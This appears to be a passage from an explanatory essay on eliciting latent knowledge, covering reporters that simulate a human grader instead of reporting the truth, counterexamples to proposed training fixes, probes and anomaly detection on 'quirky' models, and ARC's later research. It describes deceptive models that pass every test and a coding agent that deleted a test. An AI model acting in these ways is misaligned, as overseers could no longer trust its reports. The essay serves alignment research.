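An honest answer can be false if the agent is mistaken. Suppose the people or software grading the answers never make a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that selects agents only by their behaviour, with no preference among those that do equally well, may then produce an agent that says whatever the grader would believe. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, so in practice the outcome depends on whether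 they favour the direct translator.

### Remedies and counterexamples

ARC looked for a way to train the reporter that would work in the worst case. One researcher proposed a method, and another described a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would fail. For simplicity, ARC assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that influence it.

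One proposal is to have a person secretly plan the tampering and then label the case. The planner knows what happened even when an observer would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets these cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate someone who checks for every trick a human might invent. That reporter would get all the planner's cases right but miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

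Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, since the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size while the predictor may grow. If the predictor describes a room in terms of atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in it could become longer than the whole model of human reasoning.

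A subtler proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. It computes the theft before the final video, so penalising a reporter for using later results should favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first loops the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed the looping, its results determine that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that outputs "yes" as soon as the diamond is either safe or certain to look safe can therefore stop earlier than an honest one.

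The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers vary, but they carry no information about the diamond beyond what the video shows.

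These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary training would fail. In 2021 Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists.

### When no human sentence fits

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts in two models of the world. Translating between the two models is sometimes easy, but it can be much harder. In an easy case, the predictor records what is at each position in space, and a reporter can find the diamond by checking every position inside the vault.

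Suppose a model forecasts a town's electricity use from the morning's meter readings. Cold weather adds one unit of demand, and a working day adds another. Instead of tracking the weather and the calendar, the model tracks

q = cold + working

r = cold − working

where "cold" and "working" are each 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Day | q | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cold working day | 2 | 0 |
| Cold holiday | 1 | 1 |
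| Mild working day | 1 | −1 |
| Mild holiday | 0 | 0 |

When q is 1, "It is cold" may be true or false, and so may "It is a working day". The sentence that matches q is "It is either cold or a working day, but not both". If q had dozens of influences instead of two, the matching sentence could be a list too long for anyone to read.

If the model has both quantities, a reporter can still recover the weather, because cold = (q + r)/2. But a model that has to predict only electricity use needs only q. On a day when q is 1, a reporter cannot tell from such a model whether it is cold. The reporter could guess that it is mild, because working days are more common than holidays, but that would be the reporter's inference and not the model's belief.

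Human concepts can also be too vague to settle a question. A predictor that tracks atoms might predict that a robber will replace the diamond with glass a few atoms at a time. Halfway through, "The diamond is in the room" would be neither clearly true nor clearly false, even if the predictor were right about every atom. Christiano and colleagues set such borderline cases aside and ask only for correct answers to straightforward questions.

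On the weakest reading of "the model believes p", a reporter could calculate whether p is true from the model's internal state. This is too weak because the reporter might derive p itself, and the model would then count as believing every logical consequence of what it represents, which is the problem of logical omniscience. A stricter reading, like algorithmic knowledge, limits how much computation the reporter may add. Belief then becomes a matter of degree, and some of a model's knowledge may take more computation to extract than any limit we would find reasonable.

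Christiano and colleagues give three informal criteria for a clear case of knowledge: the model can predict how people use the relevant words, some feature of its computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that feature helps the model perform well. The electricity model with q and r could meet the last two criteria for "It is cold" if its task also required it to tell cold holidays from mild working days, but the model with only q could not.

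Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty requires the proposition p to concern a variable in the agent's own model. They assume that people and the agent share the same variables, and leave open what an honest answer would be if the variables differed. An interpretationist could ignore internal variables and attribute beliefs based on behaviour, but more than one set of beliefs may fit that behaviour, as with the coding agent that deleted a test.

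### The case for shared concepts

The problem would be less serious if capable systems tended to arrive at concepts like ours, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that they largely do. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Researchers also find many recognisable concepts inside neural networks.

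Wentworth and Lorell prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which accounts for everything the observations have in common. If Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation alone, it can also be worked out from Bob's variable, because anything that can be worked out from either observation is something they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it.

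Temperature is their main example. We can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two distant parts of it. Once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other. Anyone who fully explains what the two parts share must therefore have a variable that determines the temperature, even if they have never heard of temperature.

The conditions are hard to meet for the vault. A superhuman predictor may agree with people about some observations, but it won't make the same predictions about everything that matters. A well-hidden theft leaves few traces, so most observations don't reveal it. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and the translation could be extremely long.

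### Do models' representations converge?

The experimental debate is about the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

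Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of many items in two models. Even for unrelated models, these scores rise with the number of activations per item, so larger models look more alike. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

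A different measure takes each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many they share. For unrelated models and n items, the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1)

With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, this is 1%, regardless of model size. To correct all the measures, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculated the scores, including the choice of the best layers. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. Items' neighbours still matched across models, but the distances between items did not.

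Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one measure of overall similarity, language models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their shared design rather than from training. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input.

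Even strong convergence between models wouldn't show that they share our concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, the convergence hypothesis may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation. Measures of convergence also average over ordinary inputs, in which a diamond that looks present nearly always is present. Two models could agree almost perfectly on such inputs even if only one of them distinguished a diamond that is present from one that only looks present.

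Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that language models do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation. They compared a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. The second could take far more compute to train. The success of truth probes shows that some of what models know has a short translation into human concepts, but not how much, because researchers can train a probe only for a concept they already have.

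### Tests on models with two personas

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe's output matches the truth when the model's answers don't. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

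They trained linear probes only on Alice's easiest questions, where a probe could have learned either what is true or what the model was about to say. They then applied the probes to Bob's hardest questions. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A baseline probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 and a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's answer.

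This suggests that a simple probe can track truth rather than the model's output, even without examples where the two differ. But the comparison was only with the model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether a probe would track truth rather than what a person would conclude from incomplete evidence. The questions also used familiar concepts such as sums and cities, so they don't test cases where the model's concepts differ from ours.

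Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which flags inputs that produce unusual internal activity and doesn't need a probe that gives the right answer. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that the detectors were reacting to the names. When they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested on held-out names, detection became harder on most tasks. No detector worked for every model and task.

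Other researchers have tried to change how the model is trained. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. Since no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, the model still has to extrapolate, and could do so in more than one way.

### From translation to explanation

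The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from translating a model's knowledge into sentences. Its next idea was to explain why the predictor's videos usually show a diamond. The usual reason is that a diamond is there and reflects light into the camera. If a new video shows a diamond for some other reason, the system raises an alarm, even if nobody has a word for what happened. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding specific enough explanations as the main technical risk.

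By 2026 this kind of anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner", according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, and nobody had stated the hope behind it as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs will resemble tested ones, since a deceptive model could behave well in every test and still be dangerous elsewhere. For simple feed-forward networks with random inputs, ARC has an algorithm that typically estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on samples. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is low enough. To do this, ARC would have to define catastrophe but would not have to translate the model's beliefs.

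*Returning to ARC*, a post by the Center's executive director, says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and the director gives this less than even odds. The post puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%.
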